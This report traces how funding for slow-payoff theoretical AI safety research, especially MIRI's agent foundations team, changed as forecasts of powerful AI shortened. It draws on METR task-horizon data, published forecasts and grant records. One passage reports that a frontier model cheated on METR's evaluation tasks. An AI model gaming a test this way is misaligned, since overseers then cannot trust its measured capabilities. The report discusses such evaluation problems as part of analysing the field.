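# Slow-payoff theoretical AI safety research as timelines shortened: what kept its funding, what lost it, and why

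## What counts as a slow research programme, and how to tell a hedge from inertia

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Most of it today is empirical alignment work, in which researchers train, test and monitor existing models. A smaller part is theoretical, and some of the theory was slow by design, meaning that its funders expected from the start to wait many years, in some cases decades, for usable results. Between 2013 and December 2026, the expected arrival of very powerful AI moved much closer, and on many estimates it will now come before a slow programme could finish. Some of these programmes closed or changed course. Others kept their funding and a few got more, and it is not obvious why.

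This report counts a programme as slow if its backers expected a slow payoff when it started. Using their current expectations would exclude every programme whose backers now think it will pay off soon, and those are some of the most interesting cases.

Slow programmes fall into roughly three families. Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of what an agent is, including an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Its researchers hope for a theory exact enough to predict what a very capable system will pursue. Work on formal guarantees aims to produce AI systems with a machine-checkable proof that they meet a stated specification under stated assumptions. Researchers in academic theory draw on fields such as learning theory and computational complexity, and hope to explain how training produces behaviour well enough to bound failures that tests have not found.

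"Timelines" are estimates of when AI will match or far exceed human abilities, and "takeoff" is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. People who compare timelines often have different events in mind. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) distinguishes between the arrival of a particular capability, its effects in the physical world, the automation of AI research, and the "point of no return" after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. The point of no return matters most for a slow programme, because a theorem is useful only while someone can still act on it. A programme would therefore have extra years after the first human-level systems if takeoff were slow, but almost none if it were fast.

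### How METR measures task length

Since 2025, forecasters have relied heavily on one series of measurements from the evaluation nonprofit METR. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, calls the series flawed but the best single piece of evidence for predicting when AI will automate coding.

The method, as set out in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, starts with tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. METR pays skilled people to do most of them and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on each task and fits a curve for the chance of success as task length grows. In simplified form, the chance of finishing a task that takes a human time t is

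p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls off. At t = h the chance is one half, so h is the agent's "50% time horizon". A two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works alone for two hours, or that it can do any two-hour job. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length and always failed on another third.

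Horizons have grown exponentially, and the growth has sped up. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision of the task suite, put the long-run doubling time at 196 days, about seven months. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, reported a horizon of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later. Cotra had predicted in January that the best model at the end of the year would reach 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40. The newest measurements, published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), were near the top of that range. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons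 now double every 3.6 months. Shortening the doubling time from seven months to 3.6 raises annual growth from a little over threefold to tenfold.

METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than any single estimate within it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human completion times through the analysis and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error shifted the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Before the November update, only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR declined to endorse any figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. Its horizon was 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than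 270 hours if it counted as success.

A tenfold increase in AI's time horizon is also harder at some task lengths than at others. The statistician Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Work inside companies is also messier than benchmark tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-based extrapolations with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's.

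In METR's November update, models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff considered none of the evaluations designed by models useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training by trial and error works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. If that pattern lasts, AI will speed up the proofs in a theoretical programme sooner than it speeds up the choice of what to define and prove.

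### How far the forecasts moved

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project have recorded their estimates unusually fully. The medians below, from the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, are for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's earliest entries are rough conversions from probabilities given at the time, and the November 2020 entry was for a point of no return rather than AGI.

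| Date of estimate | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | no record |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | no record |
| November 2020 | 2030 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the start of 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

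Kokotajlo's timelines shortened most in 2020, years before chatbots were famous, and Lifland's shortened most between 2022 and 2024. Since timelines did not shorten for everyone on a single date, a funder's decisions can only be understood in light of that funder's own estimates at the time.

The table also shows a reversal during 2025, when both forecasters moved their dates later, by about three years for Kokotajlo and four for Lifland. The AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gave a reason that many shared. Very fast progress had looked possible that year, perhaps an 8-hour horizon by August, but it had not happened. Horizons were doubling about every 135 days, compared with every 185 days in 2024, but there had been no very large jump.

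In April 2026 the AI Futures Project again moved its AGI medians earlier, this time by about a year and a half, citing faster growth in METR's time horizons and the strength of Opus 4.6. By August the group was forecasting an "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave full distributions. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, with a 10% chance by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Lifland's median was January 2030, but his 90% mark was October 2070. Using the same model and data, they differed by about two years at the median and forty years at the 90% mark, and a slow programme depends on the later dates for time to pay off.

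Forecasts shifted most sharply in November 2026. METR, which had been given unusual access inside the AI company Anthropic, estimated that AI progress there was about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put AI's own contribution at a 1.7-fold speed-up. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher", good enough to replace a company's whole human research staff, in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. The main evidence is hard for outsiders to check, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October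 2026* (2026). METR also wrote that much of that evidence had several plausible readings. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

Broader groups give later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The median expert put an 80% chance on AGI before 2100 and, if it comes, expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, expected it in 2047. Under the survey's strict definition, the system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost, and most of the panel must agree that it exists.

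The newsletter article *AGI Timelines* reports that the median date for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus fell from 2060 in 2020 to 2031 in February 2026. A reader of the AI Futures Project blog reported a median of February 2033 in September 2026, so Metaculus forecasters may have moved their estimates later while specialists moved theirs earlier.

The recent record favours the specialists, at least over short spans. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most, and experts less. Only the heads of AI companies had overestimated it, and only slightly. The expert panel's median forecast for the longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, but a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey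 closed in May. Underestimating 18 months of progress is a reason to discount a forecast for 2050, though it does not prove that the forecast is too late.

### What a shorter timeline does to a fifteen-year programme

Suppose a programme needs 15 years to produce something usable, and the result is worth V if it arrives in time and nothing otherwise. If the probability of having 15 years is p, the expected value is p × V. If p falls from 60% to 10%, the expected value falls by a factor of six, from 0.6V to 0.1V.

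Those probabilities are plausible. In early 2020 Kokotajlo gave a 40% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040, which left a 60% chance of at least twenty years without it. In August 2026 he gave a 90% chance of an automated coder by April 2030, so the chance of going 15 years without one was under 10%. Brendan Halstead, who co-wrote the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave 80% by January 2035 and 90% by January 2050, which puts the chance of 15 years without one between 10% and 20%. An automated coder would come before AGI, so the time left for research is somewhat longer than the two coder forecasts imply. The expert panel's answers imply roughly a three-in-four chance of 15 years without AGI, so a funder who believed the panel would have little reason to cut anything.

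This calculation depends heavily on other things being equal. If AI assistance shortens the programme from 15 years to 5, what matters is the probability of having 5 years, and the loss is much smaller. Partial results might also be useful to the AI systems that take over the research, in which case a programme that doesn't finish in time would still have some value. If other funders leave the field, each remaining dollar may do more. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible, so a pause, by treaty or by agreement among the companies, would restore some of the time that slow work has lost.

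### Four reasons a programme might survive

A funder may deliberately keep a slow programme as a hedge for scenarios in which there is enough time for it to pay off. Such a funder should be able to say how likely those scenarios are, and should adjust the budget as that probability changes. If the funder thinks that each doubling of spending on either kind of work adds the same value, and that success is equally valuable in long and short scenarios, the best budget split matches the probabilities of those scenarios. A fall from 60% to 10% in the chance of a long timeline would then cut the share for slow work from 60% to 10%. Higher stakes or greater neglect in the long scenario would justify a larger share, but the share should still fall as the long scenario becomes less likely. One would also expect the funder to have a stopping rule, meaning a probability or a missed result at which funding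 ends.

By contrast, a funder acting from inertia keeps renewing the same recipients' grants at about the same size, however the forecasts change. It gives its reasons after the decision, or changes them from one renewal to the next while the work stays the same. This can be sensible, because researchers who switch fields lose time and skill, and a funder who stops and restarts a team may lose it altogether. But the harm done by stopping is not evidence of what the research is now worth.

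Backers may also change their reason for funding a programme, coming to believe that the work will pay off soon by a route they did not have in mind when they began. In the best-known version, *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (Vladimir_Nesov, 2025) argues that unfinished theory can direct the AI systems that will continue it. If the change of reason is sincere, the work should change too. Nikola Jurkovic's reply lists some changes to look for: more effort on winning credibility with the people who will direct AI researchers, preparation for supervising AI agents, and postponing heavy engineering until AI makes it easier. If the grant application gives a new reason but the research plan is the same, inertia is the more likely explanation.

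Slow work may have kept its funding simply because there was more money. Suppose a funder spends 60% of a $10 million budget, or $6 million, on slow work. As timelines shorten, that share drops to 10%, but the budget grows to $60 million. Slow work still gets $6 million, so its researchers notice no change, although the funder has cut their priority by a factor of six. If a growing budget explains survival, weak programmes survive along with strong ones, newer kinds of work get most of the new money, and the cuts come when the budget stops growing. The drop in priority is visible only in shares of the budget, which funders publish far less readily than amounts.

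These explanations can all be true at once, even within one organisation, and under each of them we would expect many slow programmes to still be running, so survival alone is weak evidence for any one of them. Suppose, for illustration, that a programme has a 90% chance of surviving under a funder ruled by inertia and a 70% chance under one who hedges. Its survival would multiply the odds in favour of inertia by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, while its closure would multiply the odds in favour of a hedge by 0.3/0.1, or 3. A closure also tends to come with a public statement of reasons, which a routine renewal seldom does. That statement needs checking, because teams also close when the research fails, the founders tire or the money runs out, and "timelines got shorter" is a less embarrassing reason to give.

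Another test of whether a funder was hedging is how it responded when forecasts like Kokotajlo's and Lifland's lengthened in late 2025 and shortened again in spring 2026. A funder who followed these forecasts as a hedger would should have become slightly more willing to fund slow work after the first change and less willing after the second. Grants often run for a year or more, which makes the response harder to see, but a funder who adjusted its budget every time forecasts shortened and never when they lengthened was following something other than probabilities.

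A change of course can be as informative as a closure, and sometimes more so, because the people involved are still there to explain it. In November 2025 the British research agency ARIA dropped a planned phase of its programme on formal guarantees, a few weeks after Kokotajlo and Lifland had moved their dates later. The programme's director, David Dalrymple, had been watching the same METR measurements but drew the opposite lesson, because every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than Dalrymple expected. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) records that Dalrymple already thought it more likely than not that no team would qualify for the next phase, but had not considered cancelling it until a colleague asked, "What if we just stop it right now?"

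## How MIRI built an agent foundations team and closed it, 2013–2024

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, had to decide whether to stop its theoretical research years before ARIA did. It gave up its most ambitious line of research at the end of 2020 and parted with its agent foundations team in June 2024. Both times, its leaders said the work was too slow for the time left. MIRI has explained its changes of strategy publicly since 2013, so readers can check how much timelines influenced these decisions.

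### The turn to mathematics

Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, hoping to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within a few years Yudkowsky had concluded that greater intelligence would not bring greater morality, and the institute turned to making such AI safe. Until 2012 it put much of its effort into outreach, including an annual conference called the Singularity Summit. It then sold the Summit and, according to MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), put most of the money into a special fund for researchers on "Friendly AI", its term for a self-improving AI with humane values.

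In April of that year MIRI (2013) explained why it was moving to mathematics. It separated "philosophy problems", which nobody could yet state clearly, from "math problems", which any mathematician with the right background could pick up. It hoped to turn philosophy problems into math problems over time, as Claude Shannon had done for the concept of information. Mathematical research was also easier to buy than philosophy or strategy research. Further workshops for four to eight people would cost about $5,000 each. Academics also noticed mathematical work sooner, and within hours of posting a draft result, MIRI had a comment from the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers.

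None of these reasons depended on when powerful AI would arrive. MIRI's director at the time gave another reason that depended more on timing, which was that humanity would be better off if more of this research existed when it became clear that AGI was near.

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out MIRI's first research agenda. Much of the agenda concerned how "highly reliable" agents should model the world, make decisions, handle uncertainty about logic, and reason about agents more intelligent than themselves. Nate Soares later became the institute's executive director.

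### Agents inside the world they reason about

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys what a theory of agents that are part of their environment would have to explain. It contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game through a screen and a controller, with Emmy, who is part of the world she is trying to change. Existing theories describe agents like Alexei. The best known, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, considers every computable environment and picks the action with the highest expected reward. But AIXI is uncomputable, so it cannot be part of any environment it considers.

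Emmy's situation raises four connected problems. In decision theory, the problem is to explain what "choosing the best action" means when the choice is just another fact about the world. For embedded world-models, it is how an agent can reason well when it is too small to hold even one full description of its surroundings. Robust delegation is the problem of creating a more intelligent successor that will not use its intelligence against its creator. Subsystem alignment is the problem of keeping an agent's own parts, such as a search process it has started, from pursuing their own goals.

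The "five-and-ten problem" shows how strange the difficulties get. An agent can take $5 or $10 and wants the most money. It knows its own source code and looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5; otherwise it takes the $10.

Let P be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". If the agent finds a proof of P, it takes the $5, which makes the first half of P true. The second half is also true, because the agent does not take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is always true. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the agent can prove that too. By Löb's theorem, an agent that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P, so it will prove P and take the $5 if it searches long enough.

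Demski and Garrabrant use this agent, which nobody expected to build, to show that a natural definition of "what would happen if I did otherwise" fails. Researchers had no agreed replacement and no benchmark to improve on, so progress depended on someone finding a better definition and persuading others that it was better.

### Logical induction

MIRI's best-known result deals with one part of the problem, uncertainty about mathematical facts. An agent smaller than its world cannot work out every consequence of what it knows, so it needs sensible guesses. Ordinary probability theory does not allow them, because it requires a reasoner to be at least as sure of a consequence as of the statement it follows from. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect Bayesian would have to be certain of the digit without calculating it.

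*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. A slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences each day, and traders buy and sell shares in response to that day's prices.

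A good reasoner, by definition, is one that nobody can keep making money from. Let V(n, W) be the value of a trader's cash and shares on day n if W is the true state of affairs, where W can be any assignment of "true" and "false" consistent with that day's list. A trader exploits the market if V(n, W) has a lower limit but no upper limit, which means the trader has bounded risk and unbounded possible profit. A trader is efficient if it can work out its trades for day n in time at most polynomial in n, and a logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader exploits.

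This condition means that every price in a logical inductor must settle down. If the price of some sentence kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents for ever, a trader who held at most one share at a time could buy low and sell high, earn at least 20 cents on each swing, and never risk much. That trader would exploit the market, which the condition rules out. Similar arguments show that the final prices obey the laws of probability, and that prices come to reflect any pattern an efficient trader could spot, often long before the theorem prover confirms it. For example, if the digits of π look random to every efficient method, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

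Logical inductors also come to treat their own later probabilities as reliable. If a logical inductor conditions on later giving a sentence a probability above 95%, it eventually gives that sentence a probability of at least about 95%. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, list twelve properties that people have wanted such a reasoner to have. They designed logical inductors so that a computer can calculate the probabilities and nobody can exploit them in practice, then proved that the other ten properties follow from these two.

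They also gave an algorithm. On day n, it takes the first n traders from a list of all efficient traders, caps each one's losses, and combines them into one large trader, giving less weight to those further down the list. It then looks for prices at which the large trader can hardly profit. If prices are raised for whatever the trader would buy and lowered for whatever it would sell, a theorem of Brouwer guarantees that some set of prices stays the same. At those prices the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot profit. The algorithm finds a close approximation to them, which limits the trader's gain on day n to 2⁻ⁿ dollars. Since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, the trader's lifetime profit is at most $1.

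The algorithm finds these prices by trying every possible set until one works. Garrabrant and colleagues called it "ultimately impractical". It does not select which questions to work on, and its guarantees hold only in the long run.

The last limitation is that, although a logical inductor will eventually be right, no one can calculate in advance how long that will take, even with a faster computer. Suppose a program could calculate, for any provable sentence and any threshold below $1, a day after which the sentence's price stays above that threshold. One could then decide whether a sentence is provable by searching for a proof while also checking whether its price falls below any of these thresholds after the calculated day. If the sentence is provable, the proof search succeeds. If it is not, its price settles somewhere below $1, and the price check succeeds at a high enough threshold.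 No program can decide provability in general, so no program can calculate these days.

In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) agreed with critics that the research was impractical. Machine learning researchers did not use logical induction, and it was not meant for them to use. Soares valued it because it gave a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, which nobody had been able to write down a few years earlier. Soares called this kind of progress "deconfusion" and expected it to be partly serial, because some confusions can't be cleared up until others have been. If that is right, more money and more researchers can speed up the work only so much, which puts a programme of this kind at a disadvantage when timelines shrink.

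### From proofs to software, 2017–2020

To make faster progress, MIRI began new research in 2017 that relied on building software, much of it in the programming language Haskell, to test its researchers' intuitions. The boldest aim was to replace gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, with a form of optimisation whose workings people could understand from the start. Soares thought that good engineers could now speed up MIRI's research, whereas previously only an unusual kind of mathematician could. MIRI continued its agent foundations research at the same time.

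Soares wrote that "haste is essential", but also that MIRI's staff disagreed widely about timelines. MIRI's policy of keeping most new results private reflected that uncertainty. It feared that a real theory of optimisation might help others build more capable AI. This risk was greatest if they would have many years to use the theory, and smaller if deep learning was already close to AGI. Soares did not want to commit MIRI to publishing if that was safe only under short timelines, and accepted that secrecy would make it harder to recruit researchers, get outside criticism and raise money.

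The software research lasted about three years. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quoted Soares as saying it had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. This was partly because they "were moving too slowly", given how far off AGI might be and how hard they thought alignment was. Soares could not tell whether the problem was the execution, the subject's difficulty or the underlying theory. Some staff left and others tried to rescue the work. A MIRI employee has since described another large project, in 2020 and 2021, as a speculative bet that was worth making but produced essentially nothing.

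### Who paid for it

Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. The funder had serious doubts at first. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records a $500,000 grant in August 2016, made "despite strong reservations" about the research. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016), the funder's advisers agreed that agent foundations was unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy was therefore already tying the work's value to timelines eight years before MIRI closed the team.

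Open Philanthropy nevertheless increased its support when it renewed it in 2017, granting $3.75 million over three years. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) reported that the funder now wanted to cover about half of MIRI's budget, which at $1.25 million a year implies an annual budget of around $2.5 million. In 2019 Open Philanthropy supplemented that grant on the recommendation of a committee. By then MIRI had also raised almost $1 million from 345 donors (MIRI, 2018), and from 2020 it received large grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which follows the advice of several independent recommenders.

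| Date | Source of money | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $500,000 |
| October 2017 | Open Philanthropy, over three years | $3,750,000 |
| Late 2018 | MIRI's public fundraiser | $946,981 |
| February 2019 | Open Philanthropy, over two years | $2,652,500 |
| April 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $7,703,750 |
| 2020 | SFF | $903,000 |
| 2020 | Other contributors | about $1.1 million |

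The Open Philanthropy grants add up to $14.6 million. MIRI counted $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy in 2020, so it evidently received the money in instalments. The 2020 amount was about two-thirds of the support MIRI listed for that year and almost nine times the 2016 grant. MIRI spent just over $7.4 million in 2020, some of it on moving staff out of Berkeley during the pandemic.

These grants do not look like a hedge sized to the chance of long timelines. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020) describes the pros and cons as much the same as before, but the new grant was nearly three times as large as the last. A committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements, and the committee's enthusiasm or a growing budget would explain the increase more simply. The grants were also for general support, so they funded MIRI's secret software research as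 well as agent foundations, and they do not show how much Open Philanthropy valued each.

MIRI did not close the team for lack of money. MIRI (2024) reported spending $5.4 million to $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, and it had not needed a formal fundraiser since 2019. It expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years, and to spend more in 2025 than in 2024.

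### The move to policy and the end of the team

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan while supporting its older research on a smaller scale. In October 2023 Malo Bourgon, its chief operating officer, became chief executive, and Soares became president. MIRI said that Soares would stay on the board.

In January 2024, MIRI's new strategy put policy and communications ahead of research. Stewart, of MIRI's communications team, wrote in the April newsletter that MIRI had changed strategy because it had become more pessimistic about humanity solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt frontier AI for a very long time. Events in 2023 had encouraged that hope. An article by Yudkowsky was the most viewed page on *TIME*'s website for a week. When Bourgon attended a US Senate forum in December, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened it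 by asking everyone for their probability of an AI doomsday.

In June 2024 MIRI announced that its agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored the team, but as AI advanced, they had come to doubt that such work would produce significant results "within the relevant timeframes". Senior leaders had considered giving the team a new focus, or keeping it as an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella with its own restricted funding, but decided that a complete separation made more sense.

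### How much of this was about timelines

The most direct reason for closing the team was lack of time. In December 2024 MIRI wrote that alignment research, its own and everyone else's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". Whether research is too slow depends on when AGI arrives, and between mid-2022 and January 2024 Lifland had brought his median date for AGI forward by twelve years.

But MIRI's own estimates left a fair amount of time. When it polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate of the time until AGI was nine years and the mean was 14.6, with one person answering 52. If a research programme needs nine years and has an even chance of getting them, its value is halved. A funder confident in the research would not usually drop it for that reason alone. Soares and Yudkowsky must also have thought that the work needed much longer than nine years, or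 that it would probably fail however long it had.

There is good evidence that they thought so. By January 2024 both believed that humanity should find ways to make people more intelligent before attempting technical alignment. Someone with that view would have little hope for a team of present-day mathematicians even if AGI were 40 years away.

Disappointing results also mattered, but the failure MIRI's leaders had admitted was in the software research, and the announcement of the team's departure called its work "stellar". A MIRI staff member, who was glad the work existed, told a reader that the leadership no longer had enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it.

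The new hope for international agreements should have helped the team, since a long halt would give slow research the years it lacked. One reader of MIRI's announcement asked why an organisation campaigning for a pause would not want to sponsor the work that the pause was for. The reader added that even if enhanced humans were to solve alignment, they would benefit from having as much earlier research as possible. A MIRI staff member replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and remained open to projects that would be valuable only if there were a pause, but did not have enough hope in this one. Better prospects for an agreement explain why MIRI wanted to focus elsewhere, but not why agent foundations had become less promising.

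The change of chief executive had nothing to do with timelines, and it probably mattered least, because the team's two original sponsors had themselves lost faith in it and were still senior figures at MIRI. The change did come eight months before the team left, and a new chief executive can more easily end a predecessor's project.

Shorter timelines therefore helped cause the closure, but leaders with more faith in the research could have accepted the same forecasts and kept the agent foundations team. MIRI did not close the team until three and a half years after Soares and Yudkowsky complained about the pace of their own research in December 2020.

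### After the closure

The researchers left without a new institution to go to. One supporter drafted an open letter against the closure but later came to think that they would do better in an organisation that believed in their work. The supporter had been looking for a fiscal sponsor, a charity that would receive donations on the researchers' behalf, and expected to find one for most of them. As of June, the researchers had not settled on a leader or a common agenda.

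Abram Demski published *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) on 8 August, after a little over a month out of work as a result of the closure. Demski had not yet secured a grant. Much of Demski's research time that year had gone to the discussions that led to the closure, and then to looking for jobs and grants. Demski opened an account on Patreon, a site for regular small donations, partly because it would be more pleasant to be supported by people who already valued the work than to keep justifying it in applications. One reader pointed out that an annual salary would take hundreds of supporters at $50 a month, the highest level then on offer. At that rate, 200 supporters would provide $120,000 a year. Somebody soon signed up for a new $500 level.

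Demski planned to stay with the same subject, on the advice of several people inside and outside MIRI. The main project would be "tiling agents", the study of when an agent that can modify itself will preserve properties such as safety. Demski saw this as a question about trust, because the agent has to rely on a successor whose behaviour it cannot predict in detail. The working method would change, because Demski had found secret research dispiriting and thought the lack of outside feedback had slowed it down considerably. Soares had expected secrecy to speed it up. If Demski is right, MIRI slowed an already slow programme for several years, partly to guard against misuse in a future with long timelines.

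During a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a sceptical reader asked which of the institute's past projects had succeeded. A MIRI employee, speaking personally, named the agent foundations team as a clear success for its time, because it had produced a lot of good research and many of its ideas had become basic to how people in AI discuss agency. By the standard of deconfusion, that counts as success. In 2016, Open Philanthropy's advisers had asked whether the research would reduce the danger from AI systems built with deep learning. The employee gave no example of it doing so.

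## Which smaller theoretical agendas grew, shrank or stopped, 2023–2026

The researchers who left MIRI in 2024 joined a part of the field where most groups have fewer than ten people. Much of what outsiders know about these groups comes from a yearly survey. Its third edition, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), lists each research agenda with its recent work, known critics and, where possible, its funders and estimated full-time staff. The reviewers call it shallow because they are not specialists in most of the subjects and spent only about two hours on each entry, compared with about one hour for *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024).

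Most of the staff estimates are wide ranges, so an agenda listed at "1–10" could grow from two people to nine without any change to its entry. Adding up the figures would also count some people more than once, because they appear under several agendas. In 2025 the reviewers began grouping agendas more by type of solution and less by leading researcher, so an agenda that lost its own entry may have become part of a larger one.

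Counts of published work are even less reliable. The survey linked to about 200 items in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, but according to its *Methodology* page, the increase is partly due to a more thorough search. The reviewers used language models to help sort the links, and a reader from the consultancy AE Studio complained that none of the three titles listed for the company existed, although the links led to real work.

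The 2025 edition, which covers work up to 30 November 2025, has no funding totals. The two earlier editions do, but they include only money the reviewers could find in public sources in about an hour, which leaves out private gifts and any grants they missed.

### Kosoy and Wentworth

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda aims to develop a mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and the AI systems we would want. The theory should define what it means for two such agents to be aligned, and then yield requirements for training an AI that meets the definition.

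Much of the work concerns infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents that, like Demski and Garrabrant's Emmy, are smaller than their world. An ordinary Bayesian starts with a list of complete hypotheses and can go badly wrong if none of them is true, so Kosoy lets hypotheses be incomplete. One might fix every even-numbered digit of a sequence, for example, and leave the odd ones open. Formally, a hypothesis is a set K of probability distributions, and the agent picks the policy π with the highest value of

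min over P in K of E(U | P, π)

where U is the agent's utility. This is the expected utility that the agent can count on however the open part of the world turns out. Researchers then try to prove "regret bounds", which limit how much the agent loses while learning, compared with an agent that knew the right hypothesis from the start.

The reviewers put the agenda's staff at two people in 2023 and three in both later years. Its funders in 2023 included MIRI and the research training programme MATS. By 2025 they were SFF, ARIA, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Coefficient Giving. ARIA's support, at least in 2024, was for Kosoy's contribution to work on formal guarantees, so a funder pursuing a different programme was helping to sustain this one. The reviewers found only $123,000 of announced funding for 2023 and 2024 together. That is about $20,000 per person per year for three people,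 so the reviewers probably missed a good deal of the funding.

In a note to the 2024 edition, Kosoy questioned one of the main premises of people who would drop such work. Kosoy doubted that plain foundation models (large general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots) would be transformative, and added that if they were, it would be because they were implicitly doing reinforcement learning, or learning from reward. A theory of how agents learn from reward would then still apply to them. But even if the theory is relevant, three people might not finish it in time.

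John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions starts from the hypothesis that very different minds, including AI systems, will tend to form the same concepts because the world is easiest to summarise in certain ways. If this is right, researchers might be able to find a concept such as a human value inside an AI and direct the system towards it.

Wentworth and David Lorell make this precise with "natural latents". A natural latent is a variable with two properties. The parts of a system are independent once you know it, and you can still recover it after dropping any one part. For example, suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias a thousand times. The bias is a natural latent because once you know it, seeing some flips doesn't help you predict the others, and you could estimate it well even if some flips were missing. If two agents make the same predictions about a system and each has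 a concept that is a natural latent of it, each can work out the other's concept from its own.

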